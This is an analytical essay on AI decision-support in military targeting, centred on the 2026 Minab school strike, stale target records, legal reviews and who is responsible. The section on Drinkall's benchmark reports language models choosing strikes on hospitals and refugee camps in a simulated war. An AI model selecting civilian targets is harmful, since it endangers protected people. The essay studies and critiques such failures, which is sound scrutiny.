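Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, applies the worry to proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. She argues that relying too much on computational models could displace the contextual judgement this rule requires. For example, a screen might show four expected civilian deaths from a strike on a truck, in green because the limit for that operation is five. The commander must still judge whether four deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage of striking that particular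 truck. The estimate can help her decide, as long as she doesn't treat the green display as the decision.

Kahn and colleagues reply that critics often blame the software for human error. They accept one exception. An army's procedures could require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and the fault would then lie with senior officers rather than the operator. The scholars' worry remains, because an operator's judgement is just as narrow if her orders are the cause.

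Neither CSIS nor these critics offer measurements of how well reviewers catch mistakes at different speeds. An armed force could measure this in an exercise by hiding 50 nominations it knows to be wrong among 1,000 others. If staff caught 45 of them when given a day but only 20 when given an hour, the faster review would have let 25 more errors through. The test should also include errors that no reviewer could find from the record alone, such as a clinic missing from it, to see whether anyone asks for outside evidence.

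### When approval leads straight to firing

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Putting everything in one system removes a lot of tedious work and the risk of mistyping a coordinate. But every transfer also put the detection in front of somebody who might have noticed a mistake. If five people handle a detection labelled as a launcher, and each has an independent 10% chance of spotting that it is really a cargo truck, the chance that at least one notices is 41%, compared with 10% if only one person handles it. Real colleagues tend to miss the same things, so the difference is probably smaller in practice.

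Palantir's software can link an operator's approval directly to the weapon, which removes still more of these steps. Rozouvan reports that some European militaries are further ahead than others in automating the link from sensor to weapon, and that in trials a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on. A phone can show a picture, a category and a button, but it has little room for conflicting reports or the history of a building.

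If a pilot still has to release the missile, the protection this adds depends on what the pilot can see. A pilot with a camera on the truck might notice drainage pipes under a loose tarpaulin, while one with only coordinates can check little more than whether the weapon is ready. The soldier may also learn something after approving the target, for instance if the driver gets out and starts unloading the pipes. She needs a way to withdraw her approval that reaches the pilot before the missile leaves the aircraft.

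## Keeping target records up to date

A soldier who watches a driver unload pipes from a truck can correct the truck's category within minutes. Most buildings in a target database get far less attention. An analyst may classify a building correctly and then not review the entry for ten years, while the building's occupants change.

This error differs from the four that could affect the truck. Suppose a database lists a building as an enemy naval facility. The category is sound, because such a facility is normally a military objective, and the entry was true when the analyst made it, but the building is now a school. Kamien calls such an ontology "definitionally sound but factually wrong". Somebody has to look at the building again and change the entry, because neither a better definition nor a retrained model would correct it.

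### How target databases work

The main US database of foreign military sites is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. Each site's entry has a unique number, so that an analyst, a lawyer and a ship's crew can be sure they mean the same site. The entry also gives the site's position and a code for its function. Strike planners start from these entries instead of surveying a country from scratch.

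One number can cover a whole compound. If part of the compound changes hands, someone has to give that part its own entry. Otherwise the old function code still applies to a building with a new use.

MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

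Armed forces have two main routines for catching outdated target records. In re-verification, analysts recheck a record after a set period, and software can alert them when a check is due. In target vetting, they check the intelligence behind a site proposed for a strike. US doctrine makes vetting optional, although a former senior intelligence official said skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

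A no-strike list names sites, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship, that forces may not attack unless the sites lose their protection. But a school is on the list only if somebody has noticed it and added it. A school on the grounds of an old base is especially easy to miss, because an existing database entry classifies the grounds as military.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Satellite images of the site are public, but most of what is known about the decisions inside the US military comes from anonymous officials.

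In images from 2013, the school building and a Revolutionary Guard naval base stand in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that the walls and entrances were completed in about 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website, and Reuters (2026) found archived copies that placed the school next to a Guard compound.

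At least one US analyst noticed the changes to the building and logged them in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main target database, unnamed officials told reporters. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If the imagery was that old, it dated from about 2019, when the walls and markings were already there. An analyst could probably have recognised the building as a school from that imagery if somebody had asked what it was for, though a newer photograph would have helped.

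Early in 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Three unnamed sources told CNN, in a report quoted by Common Dreams, that senior commanders had been warned that intelligence on some Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the attack on the school. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets. Analysts had updated records for mobile and more threatening sites first and had run out of time for many fixed ones.

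Staff loaded the Minab site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. It isn't publicly known whether software or a person recommended it. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated DIA data.

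After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Their members map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Former personnel say about 200 people once did this work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the number by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. According to the officials, no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the group in planning. Such reviews were routine in recent years but never mandatory. The officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

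Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds during classes. Just Security describes a third strike that probably landed nearby.

Counts of the dead in the Minab attack differ. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, gives the most detailed count, listing 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* gives the Iranian state media's figures.

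| Who reports the count | Children | All deaths |
|---|---|---|
| ABC Color | 120 | 156 |
| Los Angeles Times | At least 123 | More than 150 |
| Iran's UN ambassador in Geneva, in Reuters | 150 | Not given |
| Iranian authorities, in Human Rights Watch | Not given | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 168 | 182 |

Amnesty International also gives 156 deaths, 120 of them children. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, gives the same figures, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). These counts may share sources, but they are easier to check than a single total because they list the dead by group.

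### An inquiry without a published report

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's unnamed sources. DIA analysts usually examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence in a third stage, but nobody had ordered that stage by early July. A US official replied that the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace it.

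Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a few officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while its commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. If other target records had the same fault as the one for Minab, the people best placed to correct them may not have known what to look for.

Investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April, according to a letter from a group of senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). In October, unnamed sources said Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days would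 not yet have begun. On 27 November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had not released its conclusions and that Washington had not acknowledged responsibility.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the impact to a US attack when he testified in the House in May. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reports in *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş* that he told Congress the school lay on an active Guard missile base. This is one newspaper's paraphrase, but if it is accurate, Cooper was still describing the site much as the old entry did.

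### Old intelligence, reliance on Maven, or haste

*Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (Newser, 2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the operation told the news site Semafor that people made the mistake and AI had little to do with it. They said analysts missed the changes in the images or never entered the school in a US database. Current AI tools also play a smaller part in targeting fixed sites than moving ones. If someone had flagged the school, US procedures would have required removing it from the target list and checking again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

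This explains how the entry became false. The site was in the database before Maven existed, and the error did not come from a vision model misreading an image of the school. It explains less well why reviewers missed the error in 2026, when an internet search would have found the school.

Officials in the Pentagon's inquiry put some of the blame on overreliance on Maven. They told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If those personnel took the absence of a warning as a sign that a record was current, they made an error of omission. But nobody has shown that the people who handled the Minab record were among those who expected a warning. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A language model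 can rank a false entry and describe it fluently without giving anyone a reason to doubt it.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users of such tools often rely on understandings that differ from the contract. So Palantir could be right about its obligations, and officers at Central Command could still have wrongly believed that the software was checking the data for them. Somebody at the command should have known whether the officers or the software was supposed to check it.

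After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such checks were technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised them. Whether they would have caught the error at Minab depends on which sources they search. A check limited to databases connected to Maven would have missed the 2019 note, while one that included public maps or business listings might have found the school. Officers also now have more reason to expect a warning, so some may stop looking for errors themselves.

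CNN's sources support a third explanation, that commanders chose speed. If they are right, that choice mattered most, because the people involved knew that some of the records were unreliable, while the analysts who never updated the entry may not have noticed it was out of date. However, the reported warnings covered many targets, and no account shows that a commander knew of any specific doubt about the school.

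The United States and Israel could have rechecked fixed sites before striking them, because they chose when to start the war and buildings can't move. There is still a serious argument for haste, since planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a delay might have led to American and Israeli deaths. But the delay might have been short. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 targets carried warnings and that rechecking a fixed site takes three hours. Fifty analysts could do the work in two 12-hour shifts. The checks could take much longer, especially if they needed new satellite images, but commanders could still have moved the less urgent sites to the second or third day and checked them in the meantime.

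On the evidence so far, the entry was wrong because the intelligence was old, and the decision to go ahead was probably the main reason nobody corrected it in time. The evidence that officers relied too much on Maven is weaker, although the software did make it easier to hurry. The full report could change this ranking of causes, for example if it showed that the warnings never reached the officers who approved the site.

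### Whether an expiry date would have helped

In March 2026, Kamien proposed that every important classification include the date of its last check, its supporting evidence, and a machine-readable expiry date. After that date, software would require someone to verify the classification again before the record could enter an operational workflow. His example was a military building that had become an elementary school.

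CNN reported in July that the target-development software already contained alerts about old intelligence. If so, another date that only triggered a warning would probably have changed little. Kamien describes a stricter rule that would block an expired record until somebody checked it.

A block still needs an exception, since a commander under missile attack may have to strike a launch site whose record expired last week. But if she can override a whole list with one click, the block becomes just another warning. Having to override each record separately, with her name and a written reason, would at least make her consider the Minab site by itself. She might approve the strike anyway, but an investigator would then know who had accepted the risk.

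The date must also show when the evidence was collected. Suppose an analyst opens a record in February 2026, looks at an image from 2013 and confirms that it shows a military compound. If the software then stores "verified February 2026", the record looks current although its evidence dates from 2013. A site's record could pass several reviews this way without being corrected.

A warning may also fail to carry over from one system to another. It isn't publicly known whether the alerts that CNN described were visible in Maven. If a target's coordinates move to another program without their expiry date, officers may see no warning and assume that someone has checked the entry. That would also reconcile two accounts that seem to conflict, one in which commanders received warnings and another in which staff waited for Maven to produce them.

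The length of the period determines how much work the rule creates:

analysts needed = (number of records × hours per check × checks per year) ÷ hours an analyst works per year

If each check takes two hours and an analyst works 1,600 hours a year, checking 20,000 fixed sites once a year takes 25 analysts. Checking them every three months takes 100. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. Without enough analysts, most records would soon expire, and commanders would get used to overriding them.

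A force with few analysts has to choose which target records to check first. Starting with mobile and dangerous sites makes sense for protecting its own troops, but it leaves quiet fixed sites until last, including those beside houses and schools, where a mistake may kill the most civilians. The force would do better to also consider how many people could die if a record were wrong. The time between checks could also differ for each field in a record, because a building's position may stay correct for 50 years while its function can change within months.

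Software could do part of this work. Some targeting experts want it to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This seems promising for a school with a website, but it would help less with a clinic that opened last month. An enemy could also put a false clinic on a public map to protect a depot.

Kamien argues that the military can insist on an expiry field only if it owns the data model. Minab is poor evidence for that part of his argument, because the outdated entry came from the government's own database.

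### Reading a target record

A legal adviser who opens a target record can check most of this without special tools. The entries below are invented.

| What she checks | An entry that should worry her | An entry she can test |
|---|---|---|
| Function | "Military facility" | "Naval barracks in the two northern buildings; southern building not assessed" |
| Area | One point for the whole compound | An outline and a number for each building |
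| Date | "Last reviewed February 2026" | "Newest image examined: January 2026" |
| Evidence | "Known site" | Numbered images and reports, with the analyst's reasons |
| Civilians nearby | "None found" | "No-strike list and public maps searched on 20 February; nothing within 300 metres" |
| Unconnected notes | Blank | "Two other systems searched by hand; one note from 2019 attached" |
| Expiry | No warning visible | "Expired in 2020; override signed by a named officer, reason attached" |

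She should also find out who can correct the record and how long a correction takes to reach the strike list. An analyst who notices a playground but can only leave a comment in another program cannot fix the entry.

A parliamentary overseer has to judge thousands of records at once, and checking a random sample takes the least work. Suppose independent analysts check 60 of 1,000 fixed sites against recent images and find no false entries. The true error rate could still be about 5%, or 50 sites. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, they would need to check about 300 sites and find no false entries. The analysts should write down what each site appears to be before they see its old category.

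## Reviewing the scheme before use and assigning responsibility afterwards

Checking a sample of target records can only reveal errors already in the database. Before a system is used, reviewers decide whether it should go into service, with which categories and under what conditions. If the system later contributes to an unlawful attack, investigators will depend heavily on what the reviewers wrote down.

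### Whether the law requires a review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 applies to decision-support software. On a narrow reading, a weapon injures people or damages objects, and software that proposes a target does neither. On a broader reading, "means or method" covers anything that shapes how a force carries out attacks. The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska, for example, has argued for reviewing decision-support systems under Article 36.

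Under the narrow reading, lawyers would oddly have to examine the bomb that hit a Lavender suspect's house but not the software that put him on the list. The broader reading needs a limit, because armed forces also plan attacks with weather forecasts and spreadsheets. One workable test is whether a change in the software's output could change who or what the force attacks without anyone gathering new evidence. This test would cover a lower threshold for labelling something a "launcher" but exclude a new payroll program.

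Reviewers achieve little if they ask only whether anyone could use the software lawfully, since the answer is nearly always yes. They should also set conditions on its use. For example, they might clear a model to find launchers in open desert at a threshold of 0.70, but not to find them in towns, and not to classify people at all. Because engineers can retrain a model overnight, reviewers should also list the changes that would require a new review, such as a new class, a new region, a lower threshold or a new source of data.

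Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, note that Article 36 reviews usually come late in procurement, and they recommend starting during design. Starting early matters a lot for a data model, because an engineer can easily let a building have two uses before launch, but making that change later may also require somebody to recheck thousands of buildings that analysts entered with only one.

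### What the US rules cover

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

If an operator selects the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous and generally doesn't need that senior approval, even if its software finds and ranks the candidates. The Maven Smart System isn't a weapon, so the directive wouldn't normally cover a target list it helps to produce. Software that proposes 1,000 targets to human reviewers would therefore need no senior approval under this directive, though a missile that picks its own target could need two.

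Congress took a different approach in US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). Unlike Section 1504, which concerns ontologies, it concerns the assessment of AI models. It gives the defence secretary four deadlines:

- By 1 June 2026, set up a team from across the Pentagon, led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer.
- By 1 January 2027, choose organisations to lead on particular uses of AI.
- By 1 June 2027, complete a standard framework for assessing AI models.
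- By 1 January 2028, assess every major AI system with that framework.

The secretary must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each step, so a committee member could already ask whether the team exists and who is on it.

A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other Pentagon functions, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies, but a tool that 200 analysts used to score a million suspects would not.

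The law names technology chiefs and procurement officials to the team but no lawyers or independent testers, although the secretary may add other offices. The team's leader also heads the office that runs Maven. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, ethical principles and security. Congress didn't list the law of war or harm to civilians separately, so the team will decide whether a supplier must report how often its model misclassifies an ambulance as an army truck.

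### Testing each category separately

That figure can easily disappear in an average. Suppose a supplier tests a model on 1,000 vehicles, with these invented results:

| True class | Vehicles tested | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian car | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| Military truck | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Launcher | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Ambulance | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 959 | 96% |

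The supplier can truthfully advertise 96% accuracy. Suppose that the model classified three of the 12 ambulances it got wrong as civilian cars and nine as military trucks. Classifying an ambulance as a civilian car hides its special protection but still treats it as civilian, while classifying it as a military truck could get the patients killed. If a new version recognised six more cars and four fewer ambulances, overall accuracy would rise slightly, to 961 out of 1,000.

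Twenty ambulances are also too few to test on, because even if the model recognised all 20, its true error rate on ambulances could be as high as about 14%. Protected objects are rare in most collections of military images, so testers have to seek them out, including ambulances at night, under snow or with the red cross hidden. They should run the test at the threshold operators will use.

A test against labels can't show whether the category itself makes sense. To test the definition, reviewers could give two lawyers the same 100 case files and ask each to decide, separately, whether the person was taking a direct part in hostilities. Suppose each answers yes for 20 people and they agree on 80 of the 100 files. That sounds good, but two people who each said yes to a random 20% would agree on 68% of files by chance. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

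kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the two lawyers' agreement is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Only ten people appear on both lawyers' lists of 20. Better engineering can't make a model match both lawyers, so the command should improve the definition or the evidence before anyone labels more data.

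Lawyers can also check examples that annotators have already labelled. If Lavender's training data included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives, as +972 Magazine's source said, a lawyer who read 50 of the files might well have noticed before the army used the model.

### Athena AI

Athena AI, from a small Australian company, looks for people and objects that a force is not allowed to attack, whereas most target-recognition software looks for things to attack. Its classifier alerts the operator when it detects civilians, protected symbols, or signs of injury or surrender. This might help in cases like that of the Russian soldier who raised his hands in front of a Ukrainian drone.

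In the process Roberson and colleagues describe, a former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which someone has to make a difficult decision based on limited intelligence. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers then worked out what the law and the rules of engagement would require in each, and how to express that in code. The result was a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the model's performance and any changes in the law. A separate table lists each ethical risk, the person responsible for reducing it and the deadline for doing so.

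The team can also trace every model back to its training data, settings, results on unseen video and the standard it had to meet. An investigator could then find out which version was running on the day of an attack and what its makers knew about its weaknesses.

But Roberson and colleagues give no error rates, so their account shows a careful process without showing that the resulting system is accurate. Testing was still under way when they wrote. One of them works for the company, and most of the others work for the research centre that helped design the system.

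Looking for protected things also changes which mistakes are dangerous. A false alarm delays a lawful attack, which could cost soldiers' lives. If the system misses an ambulance, it gives no alert. If Athena AI recognised 95 of 100 ambulances, the other five could be in more danger than they would be without it, because operators who trust the system might stop looking for ambulances themselves.

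### A benchmark for language models that choose targets

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested which targets large language models choose in a simulated air war. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, covering five military targets, five dual-use targets such as a railway station, and five civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran each of three models 30 times, setting the crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

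| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also scored the expected harm of each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, using the average number of deaths in three past attacks on similar places, which gave a bridge a score of 5 and a hospital 210. The average score rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped after one answer would have missed much of the harm.

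The differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table. Only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in the number of civilian strikes was statistically clear. The differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. Changing the region had little effect on civilian strikes.

The models didn't choose civilian targets often. In each run, six countries could each take up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, which allows up to 252 choices, so a model picking at random would choose about 42 civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 chose fewer than four. However, a planner who asks for hundreds of options would still have to catch the occasional proposal to strike a refugee camp.

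Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression and that there was no human group for comparison. Newer models have replaced all three models tested, so the scores are out of date. The options had names such as "Civilian Hospital", so the benchmark tested whether a model would choose an openly civilian target. A military buyer also needs to test whether a model would recognise a clinic in a building listed as a command post, which the benchmark didn't do.

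Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The Pentagon made such a choice in 2026 when it replaced Claude in Maven. An overseer could ask whether anyone tested the old and new models on the same targeting cases before the switch.

### Four kinds of responsibility

When a classification contributes to an unlawful attack, the law provides at least four answers to the question of who is to blame, and each requires different proof.

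| Kind | Who answers | What someone must prove | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke a rule that binds it | Compensation, an apology, changes in practice |
| Criminal liability | An individual | An unlawful act and the required state of mind | Prison |
| Discipline | A service member or employee | Neglect of a duty | A reprimand, dismissal or court-martial |
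| Contract | A company | It didn't deliver what it promised | Repairs, damages or loss of the contract |

A state can be responsible even if nobody can identify a guilty individual. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA had wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but nobody faced criminal charges.

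Criminal liability is harder to establish because it depends on what a person intended or knew. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, notes that not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor normally has to prove intent and knowledge. An officer who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks lacks the intent to attack civilians, even if the mistake was careless. Some courts have accepted a lower standard, including the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

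A commander may also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by the forces under her. Under the Rome Statute, this applies to military commanders who knew or should have known about the crime. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike, instead gives the statute's less strict test for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crime or consciously disregarded clear information. Both tests require an underlying crime, and there may not be one if every subordinate made an honest mistake.

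The US military can punish carelessness under Article 92 of its criminal code, which prohibits dereliction of duty. A prosecutor needs to prove only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it. Just Security considers this the most realistic charge over Minab. But Article 92 applies to uniformed personnel, so it would not normally cover a civilian analyst or a company's engineer.

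Contract law protects the buyer rather than the people who were attacked. If a contract requires the software to give a warning when a record is more than a year old, the Pentagon can bring a claim against the supplier if it doesn't. If the contract doesn't require the warning, the Pentagon may have no claim, even if its officers believed the software gave one.

### What each person owed

The table below shows who shapes a category at each stage and what duties they have. Some of these duties come from law, and others from orders, professional standards or a contract.

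| Person | Duty | Record that could help prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the definition | Write a category that fits the law and the rules of engagement | Drafts, with a lawyer's objection that nobody answered |
| Engineer | Build the fields the definition needs and report what the software can't represent | The specification, the released version and the test results |
| Labeller | Follow the instructions and mark doubtful cases as doubtful | The instructions, and a second person's labels for the same images |
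| Threshold-setter | Estimate the extra errors before moving the threshold | A dated log of the old value, the new value and the reason |
| Database keeper | Keep entries current and pass on known doubts | The edit history, missed checks and notes in other systems |
| Approver | Do everything feasible to verify the target | The evidence on her screen, the time she spent and any warning she overrode |

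Only the last duty comes directly from the treaty rule on verification, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which binds those who "plan or decide upon an attack". That phrase arguably covers an officer who lowers a threshold mid-campaign, knowing that the new names go to strike teams, but almost certainly not someone who labelled a photograph of a truck two years earlier.

Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. According to Just Security, this duty applies throughout planning, not only when someone approves a strike. That interpretation makes it easier to apply the rule to the people who maintain target data. A Lawfare article likewise argues that failing to update no-strike lists could violate the law.

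The log should cover the whole history of the target, because a single entry can be misleading. If an approver looked at a target for 20 seconds, her check could appear poor, but she may have studied the same file for an hour the day before.

### Minab

US missiles hit the school at Minab because a record still described it as part of a naval base, and these rules can lead to different conclusions about that strike. Just Security judged in March 2026 that the strike on its face broke the rule against attacking civilian objects. Under the US approach, the strike would not have broken that rule if the attackers reasonably and in good faith believed the school was a military site, but it would have if they had been careless in believing so.

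Just Security also saw the failure to verify as a separate violation. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, but Just Security found it hard to reconcile a duty to do everything feasible with the use of years-old data on a fixed site that US forces could photograph. Human Rights Watch similarly rejected the idea that the strike was a blameless mistake.

Lawyers disagree about whether the strike on the Minab school was a crime. An article in Just Security argued that a mistake caused by an outdated record fell well short of the intent that the Rome Statute requires. But Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, published by the Asser Institute, argued that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. In her view, the failure here was so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the planners neither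 intended such an attack nor accepted the risk of one.

Bo's inference depends on what the planners looked at. If no planner opened a recent image, the visible signs of a school prove carelessness rather than awareness. In July, CNN reported that commanders had received warnings about old intelligence, which is better evidence of awareness.

Even with that evidence, recklessness can be hard to prove. Suppose a commander knows that 400 records are out of date and that about 1% of such records are wrong. She should expect about four false targets, but the risk that any particular building is one of them is only 1%. Criminal courts usually ask what a person knew about a particular attack. Under a rule that considered each building separately, she could accept four wrongful strikes without being reckless about any of them.

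In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said US forces struck while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It described this as recklessness rather than negligence. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, the report isn't binding.

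Two parts of the finding need more explanation. The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas earlier accounts blamed only the outdated record. Both could be true, in which case somebody had recent information about the site and a fresh reason to check what the building was. The word "indiscriminate" also needs explaining, because it usually means an attack that isn't aimed at a specific military target, whereas Bo describes a precise strike aimed at the school itself. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

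After the first missile struck, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile then hit. Just Security calls for investigators to establish whether anyone could see the result of the first strike and stop the remaining missiles. If somebody could, the approver's duty to verify continued after she approved the target.

The United States has not accepted the finding. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and a senior official told the Los Angeles Times that "the United States does not target civilians". President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. Both statements deny intent, but neither addresses a charge of recklessness or of failing to verify.

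Of the people in the table, the database keeper and the approver matter most here, because public accounts don't connect the error to a bad label or threshold. If the analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 had orders to update the main database, she may have neglected a duty. If nobody had given her access to it, someone more senior is at fault. Her instructions and the edit history would settle which was the case, and the log of overridden warnings would show who went ahead and why.

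Whoever set up the software could also be responsible. Bo argues that if planners fed an AI system outdated data, the failure to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. Her argument is conditional because early reports pointed to human error. She also says these systems can flag old data, so an investigator would need to establish which warnings were available in February.

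*Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik relaying Iranian state television, reports that Iran has begun its own proceedings in the United States and four European countries and is considering going to the International Criminal Court (ICC). State immunity will probably block most of the civil claims. The ICC could get jurisdiction if Iran accepted it for the period of the war, but that could also expose Iranian officials to investigation.

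A court in Tehran has also heard a claim by victims' families. The defendants neither appeared nor filed a defence, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*, so nobody challenged the families' evidence. One expert told the judge that using AI doesn't relieve people of their duty to verify a target.

### Whether AI leaves a responsibility gap

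The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". If neither the maker nor the user can predict what a machine will do, it seems unfair to blame either for the result. In targeting, an engineer could say that she didn't choose the target, and a commander could say that he couldn't have known the model would mistake a water tanker for a launcher.

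Just Security argues that existing duties already cover whoever decided to use an unpredictable model, whoever set its threshold and whoever approved the strike, and that nobody can delegate the legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm. This seems right as a statement of the law. A commander who can't tell how reliable a model is has a reason to check its output, and that uncertainty doesn't excuse relying on it.

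Everyone involved can have a duty and still have a fairly good defence. Suppose a threshold-setter accepts a list that is 10% wrong because he expects reviewers to spend 30 minutes on each name. The reviewers spend 20 seconds because they have heard the list is 90% right. Each side relies on a check the other isn't making. A court might find none of them reckless, although together they let hundreds of mistakes through.

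Responsibility can be hard to assign even without software. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Minab resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. AI can make the problem worse by adding people to the chain of decisions, most of whom never meet, and by making it harder to reconstruct what happened. Bo warns that opaque systems could seriously hamper investigators.

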